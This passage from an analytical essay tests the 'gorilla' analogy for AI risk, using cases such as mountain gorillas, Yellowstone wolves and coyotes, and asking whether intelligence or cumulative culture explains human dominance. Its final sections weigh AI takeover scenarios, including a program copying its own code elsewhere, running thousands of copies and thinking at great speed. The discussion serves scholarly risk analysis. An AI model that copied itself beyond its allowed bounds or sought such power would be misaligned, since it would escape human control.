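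War has been the biggest factor in the decline of Grauer's gorillas, at least in Kahuzi-Biega National Park. The government evicted thousands of indigenous Batwa people from the park in the 1970s, and in recent years campaigners for indigenous rights and conservation authorities have debated how much the Batwa contribute to the loss of wildlife. Mongabay's *Armed conflict, not Batwa people, biggest factor in decline of Grauer's gorillas* (2024) describes survey data that point to the fighting instead. Neither M23 rebels nor their opponents are fighting over gorillas, but the park has lost more forest since the rebels took control of much of the region in 2025.

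People decide what happens to the forests more directly. About half of the land where western lowland gorillas and chimpanzees live is in timber concessions, which governments grant to companies. An official who signs a concession can easily find out that gorillas live there, so any harm to them is a foreseen side effect. But logging does not have to drive gorillas out. Concessions certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, all of which have guards, have some of the highest gorilla densities.

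People do not seem to have been deciding the Cross River gorilla's fate. They once believed that hunters had wiped it out, and researchers rediscovered it only in the 1980s, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). People could not have been choosing to spare the gorilla while they thought it was extinct. Its numbers are low because people cleared forest for timber and farms and hunted in what was left, as WWF's *Cross River gorilla* explains. African Conservation Foundation's *Conservation Groups Unite to Save the World’s Rarest Gorilla* (March 2026) still put the total at fewer than 300.

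All this supports Bostrom's claim that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas. It does not establish Stuart Russell's stronger claim that other species survive only because people "deign to allow it". For that to be true, the outcome would have to change if people changed their minds.

### What happened when people decided to save mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas are a good test of human dominance because people changed their minds about them. The Virunga population fell from 275 in 1971 to 254 in 1981, as people cleared its habitat and poachers set snares. In the 1980s governments and charities began to protect it much more seriously. By 2008 there were nearly 400 gorillas, despite years of war in and around the parks.

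*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compares two levels of effort in the same forest. Rangers patrolled to protect all the gorillas, but some groups had become used to people, so guards could also stay with them all day and vets could treat them when they were badly hurt or ill. Between 1967 and 2008 these groups grew by 4.1% a year, a rate that would double their numbers in about 17 years, while the other groups shrank by 0.7% a year.

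The vets treated gorillas 112 times. If all the treated animals had died, growth would have been 2.2% a year, so treatment explains at most 40% of the difference in growth between the two kinds of group (1.9 of 4.8 percentage points). Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the guards, who kept poachers away. Nobody assigned gorillas to these groups at random, but the researchers found no sign that food supply or group size explained the difference.

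The Virungas had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the world average. The staff removed more than 1,500 snares a year, which poachers had set for antelope. People killed 26 gorillas in the closely guarded groups: militias shot 15, villagers and poachers killed eight for various reasons, and three died in snares meant for other animals.

To keep mountain gorillas alive, some people have to work every day to stop others from killing them. "Deign to allow" is therefore a poor description of how the gorillas survive, because it suggests that people only have to refrain from killing them. Their survival depends little on their own behaviour and mainly on whether the rangers or the poachers prevail, which depends on money from tourists and charities. Rwanda's park service earned about $8 million in 2008 from nearly 20,000 visits.

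The recovery is also incomplete and has drawbacks. The IUCN assessment gives mountain gorillas a recovery score of 25%, where 100% would mean viable populations playing their normal part in nature across their historical range. Visitors can infect gorillas with human diseases. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* raises the possibility that new problems with parasitic worms are a side effect of the recovery, because the growing population has little room to spread.

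### Wolves: exterminated, then invited back

American colonists wanted wolves gone because they killed livestock. Massachusetts was paying a bounty on them by the 1630s. In 1915 Congress began to fund federal hunters, who shot, trapped and poisoned wolves and dug pups out of their dens. Even in Yellowstone, a national park, the authorities killed at least 136 between 1914 and 1926. By the middle of the century, almost the only wolves left in the United States outside Alaska were in northern Minnesota. People chose this outcome and achieved it without the wolves' cooperation.

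Then the aim changed, and Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. In 1995 and 1996 the government released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone and 35 in Idaho. Yellowstone now usually has about 100, and seven western states had a total of around 2,800 at the end of 2022. In 2020 Colorado voters directed their state to bring wolves back, by a margin of less than two percentage points, and the state released the first ten in December 2023.

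A subtraction like Dahl's can measure how well people control an outcome: its probability when they aim for it, minus its probability when they aim for the opposite. Yellowstone had wolves when the government wanted them and none when it did not, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. One trial in each direction is thin evidence for a probability, though the result was very clear.

People have had almost no success in controlling coyotes. The same federal hunters tried to exterminate them with the same poisons and traps, and the government still kills tens of thousands a year, yet coyotes have spread from the western plains and deserts to every state except Hawaii. They breed faster than wolves and can live on almost anything, including rubbish. Wolves also kill coyotes, so exterminating wolves probably helped coyotes spread, which the hunters did not foresee. People's power over a species therefore depends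 on more than how clever they are or how much they want it gone.

Europe's wolves recovered with less help. Governments and farmers had wiped them out across most of western Europe by the early twentieth century, and Italy had only about 100 left in the early 1970s. Italy then protected its wolves, and broader protection came from the Bern Convention, an international treaty, in 1979 and European Union law in 1992. Wolves had walked from Italy into France by 1992, and others walked from Poland into Germany, where a pair raised pups in 2000. They found food and space because deer had multiplied and people had left many hill farms. Researchers who combined national counts estimated that Europe had at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier.

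"Deign to allow" fits these wolves much better than it fits mountain gorillas. People mostly stopped killing them, and the wolves recovered on their own. People can also withdraw some of that permission. Wolves kill about 56,000 farm animals a year in the European Union, only about 0.02% of the total, but the losses fall heavily on some sheep farmers. In 2022, a wolf killed a pony belonging to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The Commission proposed weaker protection for wolves the following year.

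The Bern Convention's members agreed to end the wolf's "strictly protected" status under the treaty from 7 March 2025. The European Union changed its own law to match in July 2025 and gave member states until January 2027 to adapt theirs. Member states may now allow more hunting, provided the wolf population stays healthy. Spain's parliament had already opened the way to hunting north of the River Duero in March 2025, through an amendment to a law on food waste. In December 2025 Germany's cabinet approved a bill to bring wolves under federal hunting law, and the US House of Representatives voted to end federal protection for most American wolves. Humans alone made these decisions, and it is too early to say how they will affect wolf numbers.

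### Dogs, and who began it

Dogs descend from wolves, and nobody knows who started the process. The oldest remains that nearly all specialists accept as a dog's are about 14,000 years old and come from a grave at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany. Genetic evidence suggests that dogs and wolves separated well before then.

The biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger argued in 2001 that wolves began their own domestication when the boldest came to eat people's scraps. Those that tolerated people got more food and left more pups, so the animals became tamer before anyone tried to breed them. If this is right, the first dogs were an unforeseen side effect of throwing away food. The main objection is that dogs are older than farming, and hunters who kept moving camp would not have left the large, permanent rubbish heaps the Coppingers had in mind.

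The rival view is that people took wolf pups from dens and raised them, as some hunting societies have done with other wild animals, and kept the ones that stayed friendly. Even if they did, they can't have been trying to breed sheepdogs, because nobody had ever seen one. An experiment in Siberia shows how far deliberate selection can go. From 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues bred only the tamest foxes on a fur farm, and within a few generations some cubs wagged their tails and whined for attention.

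People have since chosen much about dogs. Most modern breeds date from the nineteenth century, when clubs wrote down what each should look like and breeders selected for it. Flat-faced breeds such as the pug often struggle to breathe. Breeders may not have foreseen this at first, but they have long known about it and still produce pugs.

Roughly three quarters of the world's dogs roam freely, and many of them choose their own mates, so dogs bred to kennel-club standards are not typical. There are between 700 million and a billion dogs and perhaps 250,000 wolves. Measured by population, the wolves that began living with people have done extremely well, whether wolves or people started the relationship, although their descendants depend on people for most of their food.

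### Where the outcome only partly followed

Other species have also recovered after people changed how they treated them. *When population growth intensifies intergroup competition, female colobus monkeys free-ride less* describes a forest in Ghana where religious taboos once protected colobus monkeys. As the taboos weakened, the population fell to a few dozen. Villagers then asked the government for protection and started a tourist business, and by 2023 there were about 400 monkeys.

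The gibbons of Bawangling, on the Chinese island of Hainan, recovered less steadily. Poaching cut their population from an estimated 21 to 10 in 1989, and from 23 to between 10 and 13 in 2000, according to *Assessing the information‐content of messy data to reconstruct population recovery dynamics*. The population grew again each time. When a population is that small, a few poachers can undo a decade of protection by thousands of other people.

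Whales have only partly recovered since people began trying to protect them. Marine mammals weighed about 130 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 40 million now, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), even though commercial hunting of great whales has been banned for about 40 years. Some species are doing better than others. Discover Wildlife's *Mountain gorillas no longer Critically Endangered* reports that the IUCN moved the fin whale to a lower category of risk in the same update as the mountain gorilla.

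Bringing back a species does not necessarily undo what its absence caused. After wolves disappeared from Yellowstone, elk browsed the streamside willows, beavers left, and the streams cut deeper into the ground. Ecologists disagree about how much has changed since the wolves returned. One group tracked the willows for 20 years and found only weak recovery, except in plots where the researchers had built dams to replace those of the beavers.

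These examples are biased toward successes, because a failed monkey sanctuary would attract few tourists and even fewer researchers. Western lowland gorillas, by contrast, have continued to decline despite decades of legal protection. In the successful cases, either someone was there to enforce the new aim or few people had a strong reason to defy it.

### The weight of the world's mammals

A broader measure of human dominance is biomass, the total weight of all animals of a given kind. People make up 36% of the world's mammal biomass, their livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone account for 38%, and dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

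The human figure is easy to check, because 7.95 billion people at an average of 50 kilograms, including children, weigh 398 million tonnes. For livestock, researchers multiply the United Nations' counts of farm animals by typical weights in each region. Wild mammals are much harder to estimate. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) collected estimates of total numbers for several hundred species. These covered about half of the wild mammal biomass, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, and the researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate the rest from traits such as body size.

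In *Total population reports are ill-suited for global biomass estimation of wild animals*, Santini, Berzaghi and Bénitez-López (2024) objected that this probably led to gross underestimates of both the biomass and its uncertainty. They instead multiplied each species' measured local density by the size of its range. This gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species, while the original estimate was about 20 million for all wild land mammals.

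Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that researchers tend to measure density where animals are common. The alternative method implies ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts count, and 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia. Their reply is strong, and the dispute has a limited effect on the comparison with people. If 55 million tonnes replaced the whole estimate for wild land mammals, the wild share of all mammals would rise from 5% to about 8%.

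Figures for the distant past are less certain. Our World in Data estimates that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who repeat such figures have largely ignored how uncertain the starting point is. The change since 1850 is better documented. Wild mammal biomass fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while the biomass of people and their domestic animals grew to about 1.1 billion tonnes.

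Estimates of how much land people have altered depend even more on definitions. *Circling the drain* puts the figure at 70% of the land that could support plants, and says the weight of vegetation has fallen by about half since farming began. Researchers estimate the area of altered land by combining satellite images with farm and forestry statistics. They estimate the loss of vegetation by comparing what grows today with what they think would grow if nobody used the land, which they have to infer from the few places people have left alone.

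A figure like 70% can include lightly grazed grassland and managed forest as well as cities and wheat fields. The share is much lower under a stricter test. A 2020 comparison of four global maps found that about half of the land had low human influence. Livestock farming occupies 26% of the land surface, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*, and a third of all arable land is used to grow animal feed.

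Each farmer decided how many cattle to keep, but nobody decided that cattle should outweigh wild mammals several times over. Governments did badly when they tried to steer the overall result. In 2010 nearly 200 of them agreed on 20 targets for protecting nature by 2020, and the United Nations reported that they had fully met none. People have much more control over whether wolves live in Yellowstone than over the living world as a whole, even though their effect on the living world is far greater.

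### Four kinds of outcome

| Kind of outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Chosen | The extermination of wolves in most of the United States; their return to Yellowstone; the recovery of mountain gorillas; modern dog breeds |
| Foreseen side effect | Gorillas dying in snares set for antelope; farms replacing habitat today; the decline of whales in the twentieth century |
| Unforeseen side effect | The spread of coyotes after wolves had gone; the first dogs, if wolves came for scraps |
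| Attempted and failed | Exterminating coyotes; stopping the killing of western lowland gorillas; the targets for 2020 |

Whether people chose an outcome or merely caused it depends on whose aims count. A hunter who kills a gorilla gets what he wanted, the government that banned hunting does not, and the mining company whose road he used may not have thought about gorillas at all. No single agent with one plan decides what happens to western lowland gorillas, though the second premise, that "people" decide, implies that there is one.

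Cases also move from one row to another when people learn what their actions will do. The first farmers to clear a forest may not have known what lived there, but someone who clears gorilla habitat now can look up gorilla density on a map. A foreseen side effect is still not power in Bertrand Russell's sense, because the person who causes it does not want it. But he could usually have avoided it by doing something else, so it is better evidence of control than an accident. The logging companies that hired guards and kept their gorillas show that others had the choice.

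The second premise is therefore true of some species and false of others. People have decided where wolves live, and they decide from year to year whether mountain gorillas survive. They have tried and failed to decide the fate of coyotes. For most gorillas, it is more accurate to say that people determine what happens to them without choosing it.

### Oxygen and plague

Organisms with no intelligence have affected other species as much as humans have. This counts against anyone who might defend the species reply by arguing that the size of humanity's effect is enough to prove its power, whatever people intended.

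Around 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. Cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that use sunlight to make food, gave it off as waste. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It may also have broken down methane that was keeping the planet warm, helping cause a long ice age. By comparison, people have raised the share of carbon dioxide in the air from about 0.03% to a little over 0.04%.

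Effect alone does not measure power. By most estimates, plague bacteria killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the few years after 1347, a loss comparable to the 60% decline of Grauer's gorillas over about 20 years. Judged only by effect, the bacteria had roughly as much power over medieval Europeans as people have over those gorillas, but nobody would say that the bacteria decided the Europeans' fate.

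An agent that steers keeps the end fixed and changes the means. The psychologist William James illustrated this in 1890 by comparing iron filings with Romeo. If a card blocks the filings from a magnet, they press against it for ever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way round. Similarly, when patrols alone did not increase the number of mountain gorillas, people added daily guards and vets. Cyanobacteria, by contrast, would have gone on releasing oxygen whatever the oxygen did to them.

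Evolution slightly blurs the line between outcomes that are chosen and those that are merely caused. Plague bacteria can block a flea's gut, so that the starving flea bites repeatedly and spreads the infection. Natural selection produced this trait through many generations of trial and error, although it resembles a clever solution to a problem. No bacterium could have decided to spare Florence, so the ability to change aims is a better test of whether an outcome was chosen. The American government pursued two opposite aims with wolves within a single century and achieved both.

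### Destroying a species by accident

The distinction between steering and mere effect doesn't help gorillas, because extinction is the same whether people intend it or cause it as a side effect. *Shifting seas* lists the great auk, Steller's sea cow and the Caribbean monk seal among the animals that human exploitation has driven to extinction. Europeans first described the sea cow, a slow relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, in 1741. Fur hunters crossing the North Pacific killed it for food, and by 1768 it was gone. The hunters would have been better off if some sea cows had survived, and the same was true of the sealers who ate the last emus on King Island.

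Extinction is also easier to cause than to prevent, because it has to happen only once. Suppose a small population has a hypothetical 2% chance each year of dying out by accident. It would have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century. Anyone who wants to save it has to succeed every year, and if they fail, it is too late for people to change their aims. The reversals that worked for wolves and mountain gorillas were possible only because some animals were left.

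An argument about catastrophe therefore needs a weaker claim than the second premise. It requires only that people had effects that other species could neither survive nor stop, not that people decided those species' fates. Dominance, meaning lasting, one-sided dependence, is enough for that. The same is true of Cegłowski's paper-clip machine, whose goal is to get iron, not to make humans extinct.

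This weaker premise puts more weight on the claim that intelligence gave people their position. Intelligence plausibly explains people's ability to steer outcomes. Large, destructive side effects are not by themselves evidence of intelligence, since fleas were enough to spread the plague. But the hunters who ate the sea cows needed ships to reach them, and gorilla hunters use guns and logging roads. Anyone who rests the species reply on side effects has to show that human intelligence, and not just human numbers and appetite, made those effects so large.

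## Whether intelligence explains human dominance

The third premise of the species reply is that people can decide the fates of other species mainly because of a cognitive advantage. Carlsmith raises three difficulties for this premise. First, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never been able to decide the fate of mice. Second, human control over other species is limited, and it is debatable whether intelligence best explains the control people do have. Third, one person without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

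The limits on human control weaken the premise least, because the premise is about where that control comes from, and control can be extensive without being complete. The other two objections suggest that intelligence is not enough to produce dominance, for a species or for a single person.

### Chimpanzees, elephants and hand axes

Two other critics make the point about mice with different animals. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, reviewed Bostrom's book. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the assumption that "a large gain in intelligence would necessarily entail a correspondingly large increase in power". Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly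 observes that elephants do not rule gnats or have obviously more control over their environment. (Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.)

These examples refute the general rule that a more intelligent species dominates a less intelligent one, but the gorilla comparison depends only on the claim that intelligence made the difference in the human case. The examples do make prediction harder. If the step from mouse to chimpanzee brought almost no power and the step from chimpanzee to human brought a great deal, we can't infer how much power a machine would have just from knowing that it is more intelligent than people.

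The comparisons are also less clear than they look. Davis writes elsewhere in the review that nobody has a useful measure, or even a definition, of intelligence across animals, so it is hard to say how much more intelligent an elephant is than a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, but nearly all its neurons are in the cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as a human's. Chimpanzees have also had a large effect on at least one other species. At Ngogo in Uganda, an unusually large community of them hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the local colobus population fell by almost 90% in about three decades. The decline was a side effect of hunting for meat and was confined to one part of one forest.

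Davis also argues from human evolution. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans far more power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared "had no such effect". Archaeology gives him some support. According to *Genesis of Behaviorally Modern Homo sapiens*, several human species used Acheulean tools, whose best-known type is the teardrop-shaped hand axe, for more than 1.5 million years. Over that time the typical brain grew from around 900 to more than 1,200 cubic centimetres, while the hand axes changed very little.

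Stone tools are a poor record of what else people could do, because wood and hides rot. Hunters at Schöningen in Germany were making well-balanced wooden spears at least 200,000 years ago, and archaeologists know this only because waterlogged ground preserved them. Still, if bigger brains had been bringing much more power all along, the stone tools should show some sign of it.

Even modern bodies came long before anything like modern power. Discover's *What Is the Difference Between Early Modern Humans and Ancient Humans?* dates recognisably modern behaviour, such as the use of symbols, to between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, after thousands of generations in which little changed. Experts disagree about why it took so long. The archaeologist Richard Klein has suggested a genetic change that affected the brain, which would fit the third premise well. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued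 in 2000 that there was no sudden leap, because the new behaviours had appeared in Africa one at a time over a much longer period. One would expect that pattern if people with the same brains were slowly building up knowledge.

### Clever people without the right knowledge

The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge, tools and institutions that build up over generations because people learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued for it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which Carlsmith cites for his point about the unaided human. Henrich's most memorable evidence comes from explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived comfortably.

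Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861. When they got back to their depot at Cooper Creek with a third man, John King, they found that the support party had left that same day. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later made their own nardoo cakes but did not copy the local preparation, which seems to remove much of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate several pounds of nardoo a day and grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived.

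Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition is a similar case. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had hunted seals and raised children for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and came home safely.

The explorers in these comparisons were as intelligent as the local people, but their circumstances differed in other ways. More than a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned the ships, far more than any Inuit band, and the land might not have fed so many hunters however skilled they were. Amundsen, by contrast, had a crew of six. Historians still disagree about whether vitamin deficiency or hunger killed Burke and Wills. Even so, the Franklin and Burke and Wills expeditions are strong evidence that intelligence alone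 is not enough to live off unfamiliar country.

Henrich also drew on a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. So even before school, the children's clearest advantage was in learning from others.

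The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the children had a parent with them and were tested by a member of their own species, while the apes were tested by a member of another. These differences probably exaggerate the gap on the social tasks. They would not explain why the children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, where the same advantages should have helped them.

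If culture accumulates through learning from others, larger groups should have better technology, because they have more people to invent things and more people to copy. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by counting the kinds of tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish around the time of early European contact. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Population size could explain this difference even if Hawaiians were no more intelligent. The sample is small, though, and tool counts only loosely followed population, since the 8,000 Trobriand Islanders had fewer kinds than the 1,500 people of Tikopia.

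### Alice, Bob and the castaways

Grace illustrates the same idea with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Intelligence probably did produce much of Bob's power, but it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from better coordination. The most Alice can hope for is an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging. Grace's summary of what individual human-level intelligence achieves without all this is "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." (She says that she had not read Henrich's book, though she takes it to be the standard reference.)

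Grace then compares people within one society. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She doubts the objection that all humans are too close in intelligence for these comparisons to show much, because in chess the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random.

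Her account of Bob suggests a better explanation. Geniuses and average people in the same country buy from the same shops and use the same hospitals, so they share most of what makes them powerful. The earnings figures therefore compare people who share a stock of knowledge, and don't show what happens when only one side can use it, as with people and gorillas.

Among humans, large differences in technology have produced extreme differences in power without any difference in intelligence. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had thousands of attendants around him and a far larger army nearby. The Spaniards had horses and steel, which they had inherited rather than invented. They were also lucky, because the Inca empire had just been through a civil war, possibly after a European disease killed the previous ruler. It would be a serious mistake to infer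 from the outcome that Spaniards were cleverer than Incas, and Henrich and Grace think people make a similar mistake about their own species.

Cegłowski names his version of this argument after *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about seven castaways. In the text of his talk on Idle Words, he complains that people alarmed about AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when it is "distributed across our civilization and culture". The castaways include a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, but they never build a boat. He says Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to start making microchips again on a desert island.

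He is probably right about the chip designers. They would lack ore, furnaces and thousands of specialised suppliers, and much of the knowledge they relied on at work was in other people's heads. But the same argument weakens his cat example, because Hawking alone in a room with a cat is also cut off from civilisation. If intelligence belongs to a civilisation, his failure to command the cat tests only one small, isolated piece of it. That failure is poor evidence about what intelligence can do, just as the professor's failure to build a boat is poor evidence about what shipyards can do.

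The real Hawking was never cut off in this way. He could speak to an audience because he had a voice synthesiser and a computer that Intel's engineers maintained. This criticism does not apply to Cegłowski's emu example, because the soldiers had some support, though not much, from an army and a state.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that power, not intelligence, is the property that matters for analyzing AI's impacts. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and recommend studying how technology has changed humanity's power. On their account, human intelligence is special because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

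Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the point in a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that his argument treats human ability as biological. Nobody thinks a savannah-dweller brought to the present could predict an election, they say, but people with polls, training and simple software can. They write that human intelligence is special "not because of our biology, but because of our ...".

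This is hard to dispute as an account of how human power has changed over time. Human control over other species has grown enormously in the last 10,000 years, although brains have not grown. The sealers who wiped out the King Island emus needed ships and hunting dogs, and Knipling could not have eradicated any screwworm population without a way to sterilise flies. But technology gives power only to those who can use it. A cat in a modern house lives among more tools than Alice ever saw, yet the tools don't make it more powerful.

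Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied to Davis that Bostrom never claimed greater intelligence always brings a matching increase in power, and that the claim would be trivial if "intelligence" were just a name for a certain kind of power. The third premise would be trivial in the same way if intelligence meant the ability to get results in the world, since it would then amount to saying that people dominate other species because they are able to. Carlsmith avoids this by using the word for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and expressly not for the ability to achieve objectives.

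Even within that cluster, "intelligent" has two meanings. As AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* observes, people call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. Burke and Wills were highly intelligent in the first sense, and could have learned to prepare nardoo. But a Yandruwandha child would have learned it while growing up, so in the second sense the two men were less intelligent than the child when it came to living at Cooper Creek.

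### What culture needs from a brain

The obvious reply to Henrich and Grace is that culture itself depends on cognitive abilities. People have tested this by raising chimpanzees in human culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son Donald, treating the two as similarly as they could. At first Gua was ahead in some things, including obeying simple requests, but she never learned to speak. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months, by which time Donald had started copying her food calls. Later chimpanzees did better with signs, and trainers credited one, Washoe, with learning about 130. But no chimpanzee raised by humans has gone on to invent, teach and build on what people know.

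| | With human culture | Without human culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Farms, fences, poisons, gene drives | Struggles to find food, and may do worse than a chimpanzee |
| **Chimpanzee** | Learns some signs and household habits | Lives as wild chimpanzees do |

Only one of the four combinations produces dominance over other species, so human power requires both the brain and the culture. When a journalist asked the psychologist Donald Hebb whether nature or nurture contributes more to personality, he is said to have asked whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle. The same problem applies to the word "main" in the third premise, at least until someone specifies a comparison. The underlying difference between people and chimpanzees today is cognitive, because chimpanzees do not become powerful even when people share human culture with them. The difference between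 people today and people 50,000 years ago is almost entirely cultural.

The two factors are not independent either. Henrich argues that culture changed human genes, because people who were better at learning useful skills left more children. *Genesis of Behaviorally Modern Homo sapiens* describes one way this could have happened. Early tools helped *Homo erectus* get more energy from food and reduced its need for strong jaws, large teeth and a long gut, which made room for a larger brain. If so, the advantage Bostrom attributes to the brain came partly from technology that smaller-brained ancestors had already made.

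### A threshold

Chimpanzees have traditions. Some communities crack nuts with stones and others don't, and stones from Ivory Coast suggest that chimpanzees there have been doing it for more than 4,000 years. But as far as anyone can tell, they have not turned the stone into a much better nutcracker. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest difference in ability might produce such a large difference in results.

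Suppose each generation invents *n* useful techniques and passes on a fraction *f* of the ones it already has. The number of techniques then levels off at *n*/(1 − *f*), where each generation loses as many as it invents.

| Share of techniques passed on | Stock with 1 invention per generation | Stock with 2 inventions per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 100 | 200 |

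A species that becomes twice as inventive ends up with twice as much culture, while one that goes from passing on 90% of its culture to passing on 99% ends up with ten times as much. In 2012 Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland similarly found in a more elaborate simulation that accurate copying did more to build up culture than a higher rate of invention.

A true threshold appears if existing techniques also help people find new ones. Suppose each generation passes on 95% of its stock of techniques and uses that stock to develop new ones equal to 4% of it. The net loss is 1% per generation, so the stock levels off at 100 times the number of techniques invented independently each generation. If the 4% rises to 6%, gains exceed losses and the stock grows without limit in this model. Two species with very similar abilities could therefore have entirely different histories if they were on opposite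 sides of the threshold.

A threshold would answer the objection about mice, because chimpanzees could be far more intelligent than mice and still gain little power from it if both were below the threshold. It would also fit the long stagnation of the hand axe, since brains could have been growing for a million years before they were good enough to make knowledge accumulate quickly. But nobody has measured these quantities for any species, and the only evidence for where the threshold lies is that humans passed it, so it could explain almost any history.

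If there was only one threshold, and people are already past it, a machine far more intelligent than a human might gain less from its advantage than people gained from theirs over chimpanzees. If there are more thresholds further up, the gain could be just as large. Grace adds that the small changes separating human brains from those of other apes may have mostly affected communication, which would make them a poor guide to what improving an AI would do.

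### Machines and the human stock

The role of cumulative culture might seem reassuring, because a machine cleverer than any person would still be only one mind. Grace argues along these lines. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She therefore does not expect an entity somewhat cleverer than a person, working on its own, to produce better weapons than such a project. She makes an exception for work that depends on a few exceptional people. If the best mathematicians alive can solve problems up to a certain difficulty, a slightly better machine may solve one that all of humanity cannot.

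But a machine does not have to start where Alice did. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another, which would put them in a stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. She is less sure that they could get all of this knowledge, because some of it is in customs and habits that people pick up from living together, and some is built into factories whose owners could not explain it. Cegłowski likewise thinks that an AI would need a long childhood among people. AI systems have learned the written part of this knowledge from text much faster than he expected, but Grace's point about factories still stands.

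Machines could also overcome the limit of being one mind. Gray pointed out in his reply to Cegłowski that a program could copy its own code elsewhere, and Carlsmith notes that people can duplicate and edit artificial systems, and move information between them, much more easily than they can with brains. One system that did the work of two people would add little to a project that employs a hundred thousand, but fifty thousand copies would match the whole workforce, provided the work could be divided up and there were enough computers to run them. Grace accepts that total capability matters. She writes that systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

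Speed is another way to accumulate knowledge. Davis gives speed little weight, because a slower machine can do anything a faster one can if people are willing to wait. MIRI answers that the time saved is what would make a fast machine powerful. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, which might be enough to make them dominant. The example supports Henrich's explanation of human power as well as MIRI's worry, because the traveller would have an ordinary human brain and the danger would come from a thousand extra years of accumulated results.

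Getting results takes more than thinking, as MIRI partly concedes. If a discovery requires a particle accelerator, somebody has to build it first, and a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human would spend most of the construction period waiting.

### The premise repaired

The third premise needs rewording to survive these objections. It can be replaced with the claim that people dominate other species mainly because they build up knowledge and tools over generations and use them together in large numbers, and that they can do this because of cognitive abilities that no other living species has to the same degree. This claim is consistent with the chimpanzee's lack of power over mice and with the deaths of Burke and Wills. Carlsmith's unaided human is no longer a counterexample, since the new premise does not credit individuals with much power.

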